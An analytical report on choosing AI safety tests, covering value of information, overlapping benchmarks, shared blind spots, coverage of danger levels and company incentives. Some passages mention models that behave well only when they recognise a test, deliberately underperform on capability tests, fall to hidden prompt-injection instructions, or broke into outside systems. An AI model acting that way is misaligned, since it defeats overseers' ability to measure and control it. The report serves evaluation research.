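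In one of Guan's illustrations, an object is drawn from a set of triangles, numbered here 1 to 10, and circles, numbered 11 to 20. The first source reports which of two groups the object is in. One group contains triangles 1 to 8 and circles 19 and 20, and the other contains the rest. Someone who guesses the more common shape in the reported group is right 80 per cent of the time. Another source groups triangles 1 to 5 with circles 11 to 18, and by itself it allows only 65 per cent accuracy. Together the two allow 90 per cent, because the object must be in both reported groups, and often only one shape is in both. A third source, invented for this report, groups triangles 1 to 8 with circles 18 to 20. It allows 75 per cent accuracy by itself, but adding it to the first source leaves accuracy at 80 per cent, because the two sources group the objects in almost the same way.

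Participants made eight choices, each between two pairs of sources that had one source in common. The better pair allowed guesses that were 10 percentage points more accurate, but participants chose it only 56 per cent of the time. In a control version, Guan worked out the joint information in advance and showed each pair as a single source with smaller groups. Participants then chose correctly 77 per cent of the time.

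A shortcut that Guan calls common source cancellation accounted for 68 per cent of the mistakes. Participants ignored the source that both pairs shared and compared only the other two. To check this, Guan also asked them to choose between those two sources by themselves. Across the eight cases, these choices closely matched the choices between pairs (a rank correlation of 0.76), while the choices between the merged versions hardly did (0.15). Participants chose the right pair 63 per cent of the time when the better addition also looked better by itself, but only 45 per cent of the time when it looked worse.

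Participants chose sources badly even though they were good at using two at once. Given a pair, they made the best possible guess 85 per cent of the time. Thirty-two participants did so with every pair, yet the shortcut still explained about two-thirds of their wrong choices. So people who interpret a set of test results well may still be poor at deciding which tests to run.

About 82 per cent of the wrong guesses were what participants would have guessed if they had simply added up the triangles and circles in both reported groups and picked the more common shape. An overseer would make a similar mistake by counting passes and fails across a suite without asking which combinations of results a dangerous model could produce.

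An overseer can sometimes compare two candidate tests without considering the test it already has. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica proved in 2023 that adding test A is at least as useful as adding test B, whatever the existing test, if and only if every result of A either settles the question or is enough to work out B's result. For example, a report listing a model's answer to every question in a benchmark is always at least as useful as one giving only the total score from the same run. A Blackwell ranking of A above B is not enough if either test overlaps with the existing one.

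A safety team could calculate what its tests reveal together, whereas participants had to judge this by eye. But participants could see exactly how their sources overlapped, and overseers usually can't see this for their tests.

### What a duplicate costs

Suppose an overseer already has a test that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and can add one more. The first candidate catches the same 70 per cent. The second catches only 40 per cent, but independently of the existing test. An overseer who compares only the candidates' individual detection rates will choose the first, and overall detection will stay at 70 per cent. The second would catch 40 per cent of the 30 per cent that the existing test misses, raising overall detection to 82 per cent.

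The difference is even clearer if we use the costs from the earlier worked example, set the prior to 0.20, and assume that none of the tests raises false alarms.

| | Value by itself | Value added to the existing test |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate (70%, same models) | 2.60 | 0 |
| Second candidate (40%, independent) | 0 | 2.16 |

The second candidate is worthless by itself because a clean result would not justify relaxing protections. Adding it to the existing test makes a clean result reliable enough to raise the total value from 2.60 to 4.76.

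False alarms reduce this advantage. If the existing test and the second candidate each independently flag 10 per cent of safe models, 19 per cent will get at least one flag, and the second candidate adds 1.44 instead of 2.16. A perfect duplicate of the existing test adds no false alarms, but it also adds no value.

An overseer can't work out what share of dangerous models two tests will catch together from each test's sensitivity alone. If one test catches 70 per cent and the other 40 per cent, together they could catch anything from 70 per cent, if the weaker test finds nothing new, to 100 per cent, if it finds everything the stronger one misses.

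A blind spot shared by every test limits what even a large suite can detect. The next table assumes that each test catches half of all dangerous models. In one column the tests miss models independently, and in the other a fifth of dangerous models pass every test.

| Number of tests | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

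An overseer who starts with a prior of 0.20 and gets ten clean results would put the chance of danger at about 0.02 per cent if the tests are independent, but at 4.8 per cent with the shared blind spot. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 instead of 100, the overseer should relax protections only when the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. An overseer who wrongly assumed independence would therefore relax protections that should stay in place. The overseer could not detect this mistake from the ten results, because they would be the same in both cases.

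### Why AI tests can fail together

Tests in a suite can share an error when evaluators run them the same way. A team may use the same instructions, tools and time limits for all its agent tasks. If that set-up fails to draw out the model's full ability, the scores on every task will be too low, and adding tasks with the same set-up will not correct them.

Tests with different names may also rely on similar tasks and environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. Thirty-four used sandboxes (simplified, isolated environments), and 26 gave the agent only a restricted set of tools. An agent can look safe in such a test because it isn't able to do much.

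Counting the benchmarks for each risk can exaggerate how well evaluators have covered it. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks devoted mainly to risks from an agent's memory, but none tested what happens when the software around an agent shortens a long history to save space, which can silently delete an instruction such as "confirm before acting". All nine benchmarks for risks from several agents working together used sandboxes and restricted tools, so they would probably miss a danger that appears only when agents have wider powers.

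Scoring is another shared component. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on five benchmarks of harmful answers and scored the answers to each benchmark with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. Three of the methods used the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, so a weakness in that judge could affect all three. Changing the scoring method tended to shift the results more than changing the questions did, although the researchers call this comparison suggestive because their sample was small. In the most extreme case, one benchmark's own method labelled 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while another method labelled 12 per cent of the same answers that way.

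Question format also affects results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 and found that switching otherwise identical items between multiple-choice and open questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats were also scored differently, so this was a difference in measurement. For example, models appeared less prone to flattery on open questions. If every test in a suite is multiple choice, the results could all misrepresent how the model behaves in conversation.

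The most serious reason tests in a suite fail together may be that the model recognises them as tests. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test may pass every audit it recognises, including audits for different dangers. Capability tests can also fail together if the model deliberately underperforms on them. In either case, adding a test helps only if the model is less likely to recognise it or if the evidence doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

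### How far safety benchmarks agree

Researchers have begun to measure how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, which is useful but indirect evidence of overlap. The overseer needs to know how often two tests miss the same dangerous model, and measuring that would require a collection of models known to be dangerous. Two benchmarks can rank models similarly and still miss different ones near the threshold. They can also rank models differently because one benchmark is mostly noise, and adding that benchmark would contribute little.

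Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. Two of the benchmarks tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. None of the 50 InjecAgent attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, but practically all of the AgentDojo attacks on those models did. An overseer who ran only InjecAgent to test for prompt injection would have missed a severe weakness.

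Within AgentDojo, however, the rankings were similar. Its attacks take place in several simulated settings, including a bank, a travel service and an office chat system, and correlations between the four with enough data ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. For ranking models, testing in all four is more like repeating one test than running four different ones.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement in how three agent-safety benchmarks ranked 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, though the margin of error ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Such agreement helps confirm a finding, but it also means the second test adds less information.

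Estimating the overlap between two tests from only a few models is risky. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. A company that compares two tests on its last few models could therefore easily mistake a duplicate for a useful addition, or the reverse.

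The largest of these comparisons, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, suggests that labels are a poor guide to which benchmarks overlap. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked models alike. Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not, and correlations between benchmarks that shared a label were frequently close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. The researchers also sorted benchmarks into three scoring formats, and a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

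Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. Results from one common test of social bias agreed more closely with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. The correct answer to its questions is often "not answerable", and a model may miss this because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. An overseer who adds this test to a suite full of reasoning tests may learn less about bias than expected.

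How closely benchmarks agree also depends on the harm they test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks for fraud, but only 0.29 for privacy and 0.39 for a category that combined hate, harassment and violence. A second fraud benchmark will therefore often repeat the results of the first, while an overseer testing for privacy harms probably needs more than one benchmark and should first check how each defines a violation. The correlations are based on models' willingness to give harmful answers, so they are weak evidence of how far two tests of biological or cyber ability overlap.

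Duplicates do further harm when an overseer averages the scores. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, calls a benchmark redundant if it adds little new information. An equal average of the 12 gives pointing at things twice the weight of spatial reasoning about video, because two benchmarks measure pointing and only one measures spatial reasoning about video. In a safety suite with ten tests of refusal and one of sabotage, a model that scores 99 per cent on each refusal test and 20 per cent on sabotage would average 92 per cent.

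Gringras estimated how reliably an average of four safety benchmarks would distinguish between models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88. Such an average is too uncertain to base a release decision on. Likewise, the 212 benchmark scores that METR received for Claude Mythos 5.1 may contain much less evidence than 212 independent scores would.

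### Covering different levels of danger

A suite can also be lopsided because it has many tests at one level of danger and hardly any at the next. The single-scale model by Bova and colleagues shows what such gaps do. As before, *r* measures how well the tests cover each level of danger. If the AI system's true level is *yₜ*, the probability that the highest danger the tests detect is no higher than *ŷ* is:

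*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *yₜ*

To derive this, we divide the scale below the true level into tiny steps. In a step of width d*u*, the tests detect danger with probability *r*(*u*) d*u*. For the highest detection to be at *ŷ* or below, the tests must find nothing in any step between *ŷ* and the true level. Multiplying the probabilities of finding nothing in each of these steps gives the exponential.

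The earlier detection formula is one minus this probability, with *ŷ* set at the threshold. A system one unit past the threshold has an 86 per cent chance of being detected if *r* is 2 and an 18 per cent chance if *r* is 0.2.

The formula also gives the estimate's bias, which is Bova and colleagues' term for how far it falls short of the true danger. If *r* is constant and the system is high on the scale, the highest detected level is on average 1/*r* below the true one. The shortfall is half a unit when *r* is 2 but approaches five units when *r* is 0.2, so a suite with such thin coverage could make a very dangerous system look only moderately dangerous.

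Bova and colleagues simulated systems whose danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. They compared two levels of testing, one four times as sensitive as the other, and the results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5. They then reduced the rate to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. In the next table, a threshold crossing counts as missed if the tests have not detected it by the time the system reaches level 10. The delay is the average number of time steps the tests take to detect the other crossings.

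| | Crossings missed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 2 throughout | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Rate 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Rate 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Rate 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 |

With the weaker testing, the average detection delay fell from 1.5 to 1.27 when coverage got worse, because the tests now missed many crossings they would otherwise have detected late, and the average leaves out missed crossings. An overseer who judged a suite by how promptly it had caught past crossings could therefore think the suite had improved.

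The position of the gap matters too. When the researchers moved the threshold above the point where coverage drops, the tests missed more than 80 per cent of crossings, however good they were at lower levels. When they instead put nearly all the coverage above level 6, the tests could still catch the original crossing, but about one time step later. Until then, the estimate of danger was far too low, which would leave little time to prepare.

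Bova and colleagues advise testing both near the frontier and at more severe levels. Estimates based only on tests near the frontier will fall further behind as systems improve, but evaluators who test only at a distant threshold will not see the trend leading up to it. If evaluators wait, they will have to build more tests in less time and will know less about how fast danger is rising.

A small example shows why dividing the effort does fairly little harm. Suppose the frontier is at level 4 and the threshold is at level 6. Evaluators have the resources for a rate of 2 over two units of the scale, or a rate of 1 over four.

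| Where the tests go | System at 5.5: chance of seeing it has passed 4 | System at 7: chance of seeing it has passed 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All between 4 and 6 | 95% | 0% |
| All between 6 and 8 | 0% | 86% |
| Spread evenly | 78% | 63% |

Each increase in the rate adds less to detection than the one before, so halving the coverage in one range loses much less than half of the detection there. The other range gains far more than the first loses, because it had no coverage.

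*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends testing both at the level where a capability becomes dangerous and within a margin of that level. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers measure such margins in months or in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. In the model, tests with a rate of 2 over the last unit before the threshold would have an 86 per cent chance of giving a warning by the time a system reached the threshold.

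These calculations assume that new tests err independently of old ones at a given level of danger. If two tests each have a rate of 1 but always miss the same systems, evaluators who assume a combined rate of 2 would expect to catch 86 per cent of systems one unit past the threshold, but would catch only 63 per cent. Systems that deliberately underperform on every test cause a larger error. If 30 per cent of dangerous systems did so, a suite with a rate of 2 would catch 61 per cent, and no amount of similar testing could catch more than 70 per cent. Bova and colleagues recognise that such underperformance could make tests less sensitive at higher levels of danger, but leave it out of the main calculations.

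### Several dangers and false alarms

Real systems don't all fit on a single scale of danger, though assuming they do makes the mathematics manageable. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules to reach its goals less often than any other model, yet it was among the three most vulnerable to AgentDojo's hidden instructions. Grok 4.20 broke rules most often but was the least vulnerable to those instructions, so no single ranking could represent both results. A single scale may suit abilities better than behaviour, since Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of different abilities mostly rank models alike. But general reasoning tests are very different from tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

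Evaluators could apply the model separately to each kind of danger. If a system is one unit past the threshold in each of biology, cyberattack and automated research, and the tests in each area have an independent rate of 2, the chance of detecting all three crossings is 65 per cent. If the evaluators have a total rate of only 2 and divide it equally among the three areas, the chance of detecting any one crossing falls from 86 to 49 per cent. This approach still treats the dangers as separate, but Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, so a system might be dangerous before it passes any single threshold.

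The model leaves out false alarms, and this omission matters more for a suite than for a single test because the estimate depends on the highest danger that any test detects. If a suite has 20 tests for severe danger, each with an independent 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a harmless system has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Adding tests would raise that chance, and overseers who saw frequent false alarms might start to ignore real ones.

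Some common scores hide false alarms. In R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. The main score combines precision with sensitivity and gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A judge that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. One model recognised 97 per cent of the safe records but scored only 0.70. An overseer who used this score to choose a monitor for a suite might pick one that flags almost everything.

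An overseer could reduce false alarms by acting only when at least two tests flag a model. With the 20 tests above, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. But this calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and two tests that use the same faulty judge may raise the same false alarm. Requiring agreement also makes the suite miss more dangerous models. If the overseer in the earlier example acted only when both the existing test and the independent second candidate flagged a model, the pair would catch 28 per cent of dangerous models instead of 82 per cent.

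## Running tests that cannot change the decision, and avoiding tests that could

Even an overseer with a well-built suite has to decide when to stop testing. A test is useless for a decision it can't change, but people often ask for such tests. They also avoid tests that could change their plans, especially when they expect bad news.

### Asking for facts that change nothing

In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine they had taken an exam and could buy a holiday in Hawaii. People who would have bought the holiday whether they passed or failed still put off the decision until they knew the result. FORRT's online catalogue of replications includes a 2021 repeat by Ziano and colleagues in its entry *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. The repeat confirmed that people will pay to wait for such a result, but did not reproduce a related finding about gambles.

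Seeking out a useless fact can also change people's decisions. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, gave students at Princeton and Stanford imaginary decisions to make. In one, the student was a loan officer considering a graduate with a good job and an unpaid debt of $5,000. Among students told the size of the debt from the start, 71 per cent rejected the application. Other students read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out which the next day. Most people would reject the applicant even with the smaller debt, so most had no reason to wait, but 75 per cent did. They then learned that the debt was $5,000, as the first group had known all along, and 72 per cent of them approved the loan. Overall, 56 per cent of the second group approved it, compared with 29 per cent of the first.

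The students seem to have assumed that a fact worth waiting for must matter, and then decided according to whether the news was good or bad. When the alternative to the $5,000 debt was $1,000 instead of $25,000, only 29 per cent of those who waited approved the loan. Delay alone doesn't explain this. In a scenario about buying a CD player, 91 per cent bought it when they knew from the start that they also had to pay $90 for a repair, but 55 per cent did when they could wait to find out about the repair. When the stated reason for waiting was instead that the shops had closed for the day, 77 per cent bought it.

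Professional knowledge may not prevent the mistake. Princeton University describes a study in which Shafir asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Among nurses who first decided to take a compatibility test, 65 per cent were willing to donate, compared with 44 per cent of those who knew from the start that they were suitable. The choice was again hypothetical, and people may have other reasons for wanting a test. Eliaz and Schotter (2010) suggest in *Paying For Confidence* that the people in the Hawaii study may have been confused because they had different reasons for going, to reward themselves for passing or console themselves for failing. They add that physicians have many reasons to order more tests than a patient needs.

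If overseers behave like the loan officers, a useless safety test can do harm. In the earlier worked example, Test B was worthless at a prior of 0.20 because the danger remaining after a clean result still justified stronger protections. Suppose an overseer orders it anyway, waits for the result, and relaxes protections if it is clean. The expected loss is 0.10 × 10 for the models the test flags plus 0.10 × 100 for the dangerous ones it misses, or 11 in total, compared with 10 without the test. The overseer could avoid the extra loss by ignoring the result, but people seem to find it hard to ignore a result they asked for.

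### Information as a sign of competence

Organisations have further reasons to collect facts they won't use. Martha Feldman and James March described them in *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (1981), which Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises. Feldman and March wrote that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them." One reason is that the people who gather information are often not the people who use it, so they may care more about quantity than relevance. Managers also know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they collect facts about every outcome somebody might later ask about. Staff who favour one option supply evidence for it, and their rivals respond with more. Above all, a large amount of information makes a decision look careful and its makers look competent.

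A long list of safety tests could serve the same purpose. Anthropic gave METR scores from 212 benchmarks, and probably not all of them could have changed the decision to release Claude Mythos 5.1. The rest weren't necessarily collected for show. Feldman and March also noted that organisations monitor many figures that matter only when something goes wrong. A sudden fall in one of the 212 scores might reveal a fault in training, for example. An outsider can't easily distinguish monitoring from display by counting tests, but it would help to know whether anybody had decided beforehand what change in a score would prompt action.

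### When people turn extra information down

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Guan, Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel asked participants to guess the colour of a ball drawn from six blue and four red ones, for a $10 prize. Before guessing, participants could learn which of several groups contained the ball. They ranked 16 ways of dividing the balls into groups and said how much they would pay for each.

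One source showed whether the ball was among five blue balls or among the other five, of which four were red. Another gave the same information but also divided the second five into a mixed pair and three red balls. The extra detail was useless, because red was at least as good a guess as blue in both smaller groups. Participants could have ignored the division, but 77 per cent ranked the source without it higher. The dislike of detail was strong enough to cause mistakes, as 60 per cent preferred a source that was less helpful for guessing to the more detailed one.

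Participants knew how to use the information, since they made the best possible guess 98 per cent of the time. The aversion persisted when they were reminded of the guesses they had already made with each source, and when the task involved no chance. They also took longer to assess the more informative sources. Guan, Oprea and Yuksel therefore concluded that people avoid these sources because working out their value takes effort. The aversion appeared in groups that made up about two-thirds of the participants, while another quarter tended to rank more informative sources higher.

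Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the conflict. In Bastardi and Shafir's scenarios, the missing fact was simple, waiting for it had almost no downside, and participants may not have known what they wanted. They could also easily have cared about a fact such as a loan applicant's debts. In the experiment with coloured balls, the goal was fixed, the facts were dull, and more detail meant more work. The researchers had deliberately removed anything that might arouse curiosity, and they accept that people often pursue useless facts that interest them.

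Safety evaluations combine features of both settings. The subject is alarming and a headline score is easy to understand, so an executive may want one more score even if it can't affect the plan. The same executive may skip a long report on how a model failed at each step of a task because it takes effort to assess, even when it would be more useful. No experiment has tested this on overseers, so it is a guess.

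### Not wanting to know

People may avoid a useful test because they fear the result. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who decline a free medical test that could help them decide on treatment. In its theory, people value information for its practical use, but they are also curious about questions that have their attention, and they like to think about good news and avoid thinking about bad news. Learning a fact draws attention to it, so people who already expect bad news may prefer not to have it confirmed.

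The researchers tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people, using information that had no practical value. In one, 498 people took an easy or a hard test of recognising emotions in photographs. Each person then saw two possible scores, one of them their own, and could do a dull three-minute task to find out which was theirs. The scores were sometimes both above average and sometimes both below, and people were more willing to do the task when they expected good news.

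People were also more curious about recent and important questions. Among those who had failed to solve a picture puzzle, 64 per cent kept clicking until they saw the answer when offered it immediately, compared with 38 per cent when offered it a day later. In another experiment, 42 per cent completed the dull task to learn their exact score on the emotions test when a $1 bonus depended on the test, compared with 31 per cent when the bonus was five cents. Both groups knew that learning the score could not affect the bonus.

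These results suggest that overseers may most want to test when the stakes are highest, which is not always when a test is most useful. When the expected harm is high enough, as in parts of the earlier table of priors and losses, an overseer should apply stronger protections without testing first. Overseers may also lose interest in testing as time passes after an incident. Testing more after an incident is often sensible, because the incident raises the estimated chance of danger. But if that estimate is still as high a few months later and the overseer has stopped asking for tests, a likely explanation is that the overseer has lost interest.

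People can also protect themselves by choosing vague feedback instead of refusing feedback altogether. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020), participants took an intelligence test and then estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half of their group. Accurate estimates gave them the best chance of winning £6. Some participants chose what kind of imperfect signals to get about their rank, and then received three. A control group did the same for a randomly drawn number, which was unrelated to their abilities.

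Participants choosing among signals about their own intelligence were more likely to pick less informative ones. They were also more likely to pick signals that delivered bad news as an unlabelled grey ball instead of a red one with an explicit description. The two balls carried the same information, but people adjusted their estimates less after a grey one. This happened only when the signal was about their intelligence, so the grey balls were not simply harder to understand. By the end, people who received balanced and explicit feedback were no longer overconfident on average, while those who received vaguer feedback still were. Participants did not prefer signals that were more conclusive about good news than bad, unlike those studied by Masatlioglu and colleagues, who liked clues that could prove good news.

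People may find it easier to justify avoiding information when somebody else would suffer the harm. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), participants chose between two payments without knowing which was better for another person. They could find out before choosing, but many did not. People who could avoid the information made more selfish choices than people who had to see it. A company deciding whether to look for dangers to the public is in a somewhat similar position, although it would also suffer some of the harm.

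It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI companies. People who spent months training a model may take a dangerous result personally, but the same result is good news for a red team, which earns credit for finding danger. A company may also avoid a test because a written record of danger could be used against it in court, which is more a calculation than a bias. There is also some evidence against avoidance. Anthropic, for example, greatly widened its search for incidents after finding that its models had broken into outside systems.

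### What result would have changed the company's mind

A test result does little to inform a decision if nobody has said what it would mean. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that company reports were full of such results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said their tests showed certain models were not too dangerous, but they rarely explained how the results supported that conclusion or what results would have changed their minds.

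OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests and came close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say what scores would have led it to conclude that they could. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of biological and similar risks, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision rested on. It had earlier called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. When it reported the same test for its next models, it said they were below the threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

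Stein-Perlman mostly complained about missing explanations, and he accepted that some conclusions were plausible. For instance, Google DeepMind's results on cyberattack were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous. He also doubted that evaluations mattered much in practice, because he expected their results to have little effect on companies' protections or release decisions.

One reader objected that the argument was somewhat circular, since someone first has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that tests at the time did not require a model to remember a long project or learn as it worked, so even an excellent score was weak evidence that the model could do real harm. This argument is reasonable, but a company that accepts it should publish it. It also implies that those tests could hardly have changed any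 decision. A third reader thought the published results understated the danger and reported using Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic's 2026 reports partly address the complaint. In February the company explained which scores on one set of research tasks would have reassured it, though no score could have confirmed the concern. In August it acknowledged how many of its claims about misalignment depended on its claim about covert capabilities, so readers at least know which claim to check first. Its threshold for automated research is more definite, and the company has since said that the threshold has been met.

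Anthropic no longer names its decisive tests in advance, which makes it harder to know beforehand what would count. OpenAI's rule that automated tests must have a warning score was already in force when Stein-Perlman wrote, so it doesn't guarantee a full explanation in the published reports. OpenAI labels two of its newer biology tests "exploratory", which suggests that readers should not treat them as decisive. Overall, companies now seem to explain more of their reasoning but still commit to few numbers in advance.

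The prediction that results would make little difference has been less accurate, since test results contributed to both OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 and the stronger protections on GPT-6 Astra.

### When a company assumes the danger

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because protections would stop people from misusing it if the model has it. For biological weapons, the leading companies relied on the first argument until May 2025, when Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities.

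This changes which tests are worth running. Suppose the costs are the same as in the worked example, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the stronger protections have a gap that makes them useless. The overseer can also delay the release and repair any gap, which costs 40 in total and removes the harm. A safeguard test finds 70 per cent of gaps and raises no false alarms. The next table compares it with Tests A and B, which measure capability.

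| Prior chance of danger | Plan without a test | Value of Test A | Value of Test B | Value of safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Standard protections | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Stronger protections | 0 | 0 | 7 |

At a prior of 0.05, the overseer doesn't plan to use the stronger protections, so a gap in them wouldn't matter. At 0.80, neither capability test can change the plan. Even after a clean result from Test A, the chance of danger would be 25 per cent, which is too high for the overseer to relax the protections. The safeguard test finds a gap 14 per cent of the time. Releasing the model with that gap would lead to an average loss of 90, and repairing it saves 50, so the test is worth 7.

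Test A can still be worth running when a company has added protections only as a precaution. At a prior of 0.20, the overseer would also choose stronger protections, but Test A is worth 4.1 because a clean result would justify removing them. If the company intends to keep the protections whatever the test shows, Test A is worth nothing for this decision at any prior.

When companies began to rely on protections, only some published good evidence that these worked. Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' claims in 2025 and thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence for their filters, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. xAI reported that its model refused almost all harmful requests, but he noted that it did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

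A safeguard test also has to measure the protections that users actually face. Stein-Perlman considered some companies' filters adequate if enabled, but it was unclear whether they were always on. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters shows that this can be a problem. A bounty for breaking a filter tests its strength only while it is running, so overseers also need to check how often it runs. A filter also offers no protection against someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Stein-Perlman considered theft a much larger problem than misuse through a company's own service, so tests of a company's security may be more useful than another test of its filters.

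Capability tests still matter for other decisions. A model that has passed one threshold may be close to the next, which requires different protections. Anthropic, for example, still had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help people make new weapons as well as known ones. Detailed results can also help a company decide which requests its filters should block.

### Testing a model that is plainly too weak

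An expensive test can also be wasteful when a model is almost certainly harmless. If the prior is 0.001 and the loss from a dangerous release is 100, perfect information is worth only 0.09. If the 10 units that stronger protections cost represent $10 million, perfect information is worth $90,000, and a laboratory trial that costs more than that wastes money even if its results are always correct. But if the loss is 10,000, perfect information is worth almost $10 million. The overseer therefore has to consider both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be.

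Stein-Perlman recommends starting with an easier version of the expensive test. If every model that could pass the full test would also pass the easier one, a model that fails the easier one doesn't need the full test. An easier version can also be more informative, because a hard test may give every weak model a score near zero. If the company instead uses a cheap test that isn't an easier version of the full one, it has to set the warning score low enough to catch models that would do badly on the cheap test but well on the full test. Either way, the company needs to have the full test ready when a model passes the cheap one, or be prepared to pause.

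This approach depends on drawing out the model's full ability, which companies have not always done. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Google DeepMind first scored one of its models at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then at about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts. A model that looks clearly incapable may only have had a poor set-up, and improving it may be a better use of money than running a larger trial.

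Some tests that can't affect the current release are useful for later ones. METR could use trends to judge Claude Mythos 5 only because evaluators had tested earlier models, including many that posed little danger. Google's alert thresholds also depend on estimating how much a model might improve before the next full assessment, which is difficult without past results.

Testing weak models can also reveal faults in the tests. Many models are almost certainly harmless, so any flag on one of them is a false alarm. Suppose a new test flags three of ten such models. If errors are independent, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag three or more only about 1 per cent of the time, so the new test's rate is probably well above 5 per cent. The rate may be higher still for harmless models close to the threshold. These trials also give staff time to fix broken tasks before a release depends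 on them.

Finally, results that a company doesn't need may change an outsider's mind. METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows that evaluations can help an independent evaluator, though Stein-Perlman was sceptical that they did much to inform governments. Anthropic had already reached its own conclusion about automated research when it gave METR extra internal evidence, but that evidence helped persuade METR that the risk was very low.

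## How company interests shape the choice of tests

A company can turn down a useful test even if it doesn't fear the result. It usually pays for the test and any delay that follows, but most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are outside the company. So even a company that judged its own interests perfectly could choose tests that serve the public badly.

### What a test is worth to the company

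This example uses Tests A and B again, with the same costs and a prior of 0.20. Test A is sensitive but raises many false alarms, while Test B misses half the dangerous models but never flags a safe one. In this example, the company bears only 30 of the 100 units of harm from releasing a dangerous model with standard protections, because the rest falls on people who cannot recover their losses from the company.

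Without a test, the company expects to lose 0.20 × 30 = 6 under standard protections, which is less than the 10 that stronger protections cost. So it plans to release the model with standard protections, although society's expected loss is 20. Society's costs in the next table include the company's own.

| | No test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's expected cost | 6 | 0.51 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 5.4 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 4 |
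| Society's expected cost | 20 | 0.51 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 6.1 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 11 |
| Value to the company | | 0.6 | 2 |
| Value to society | | 13.9 | 9 |

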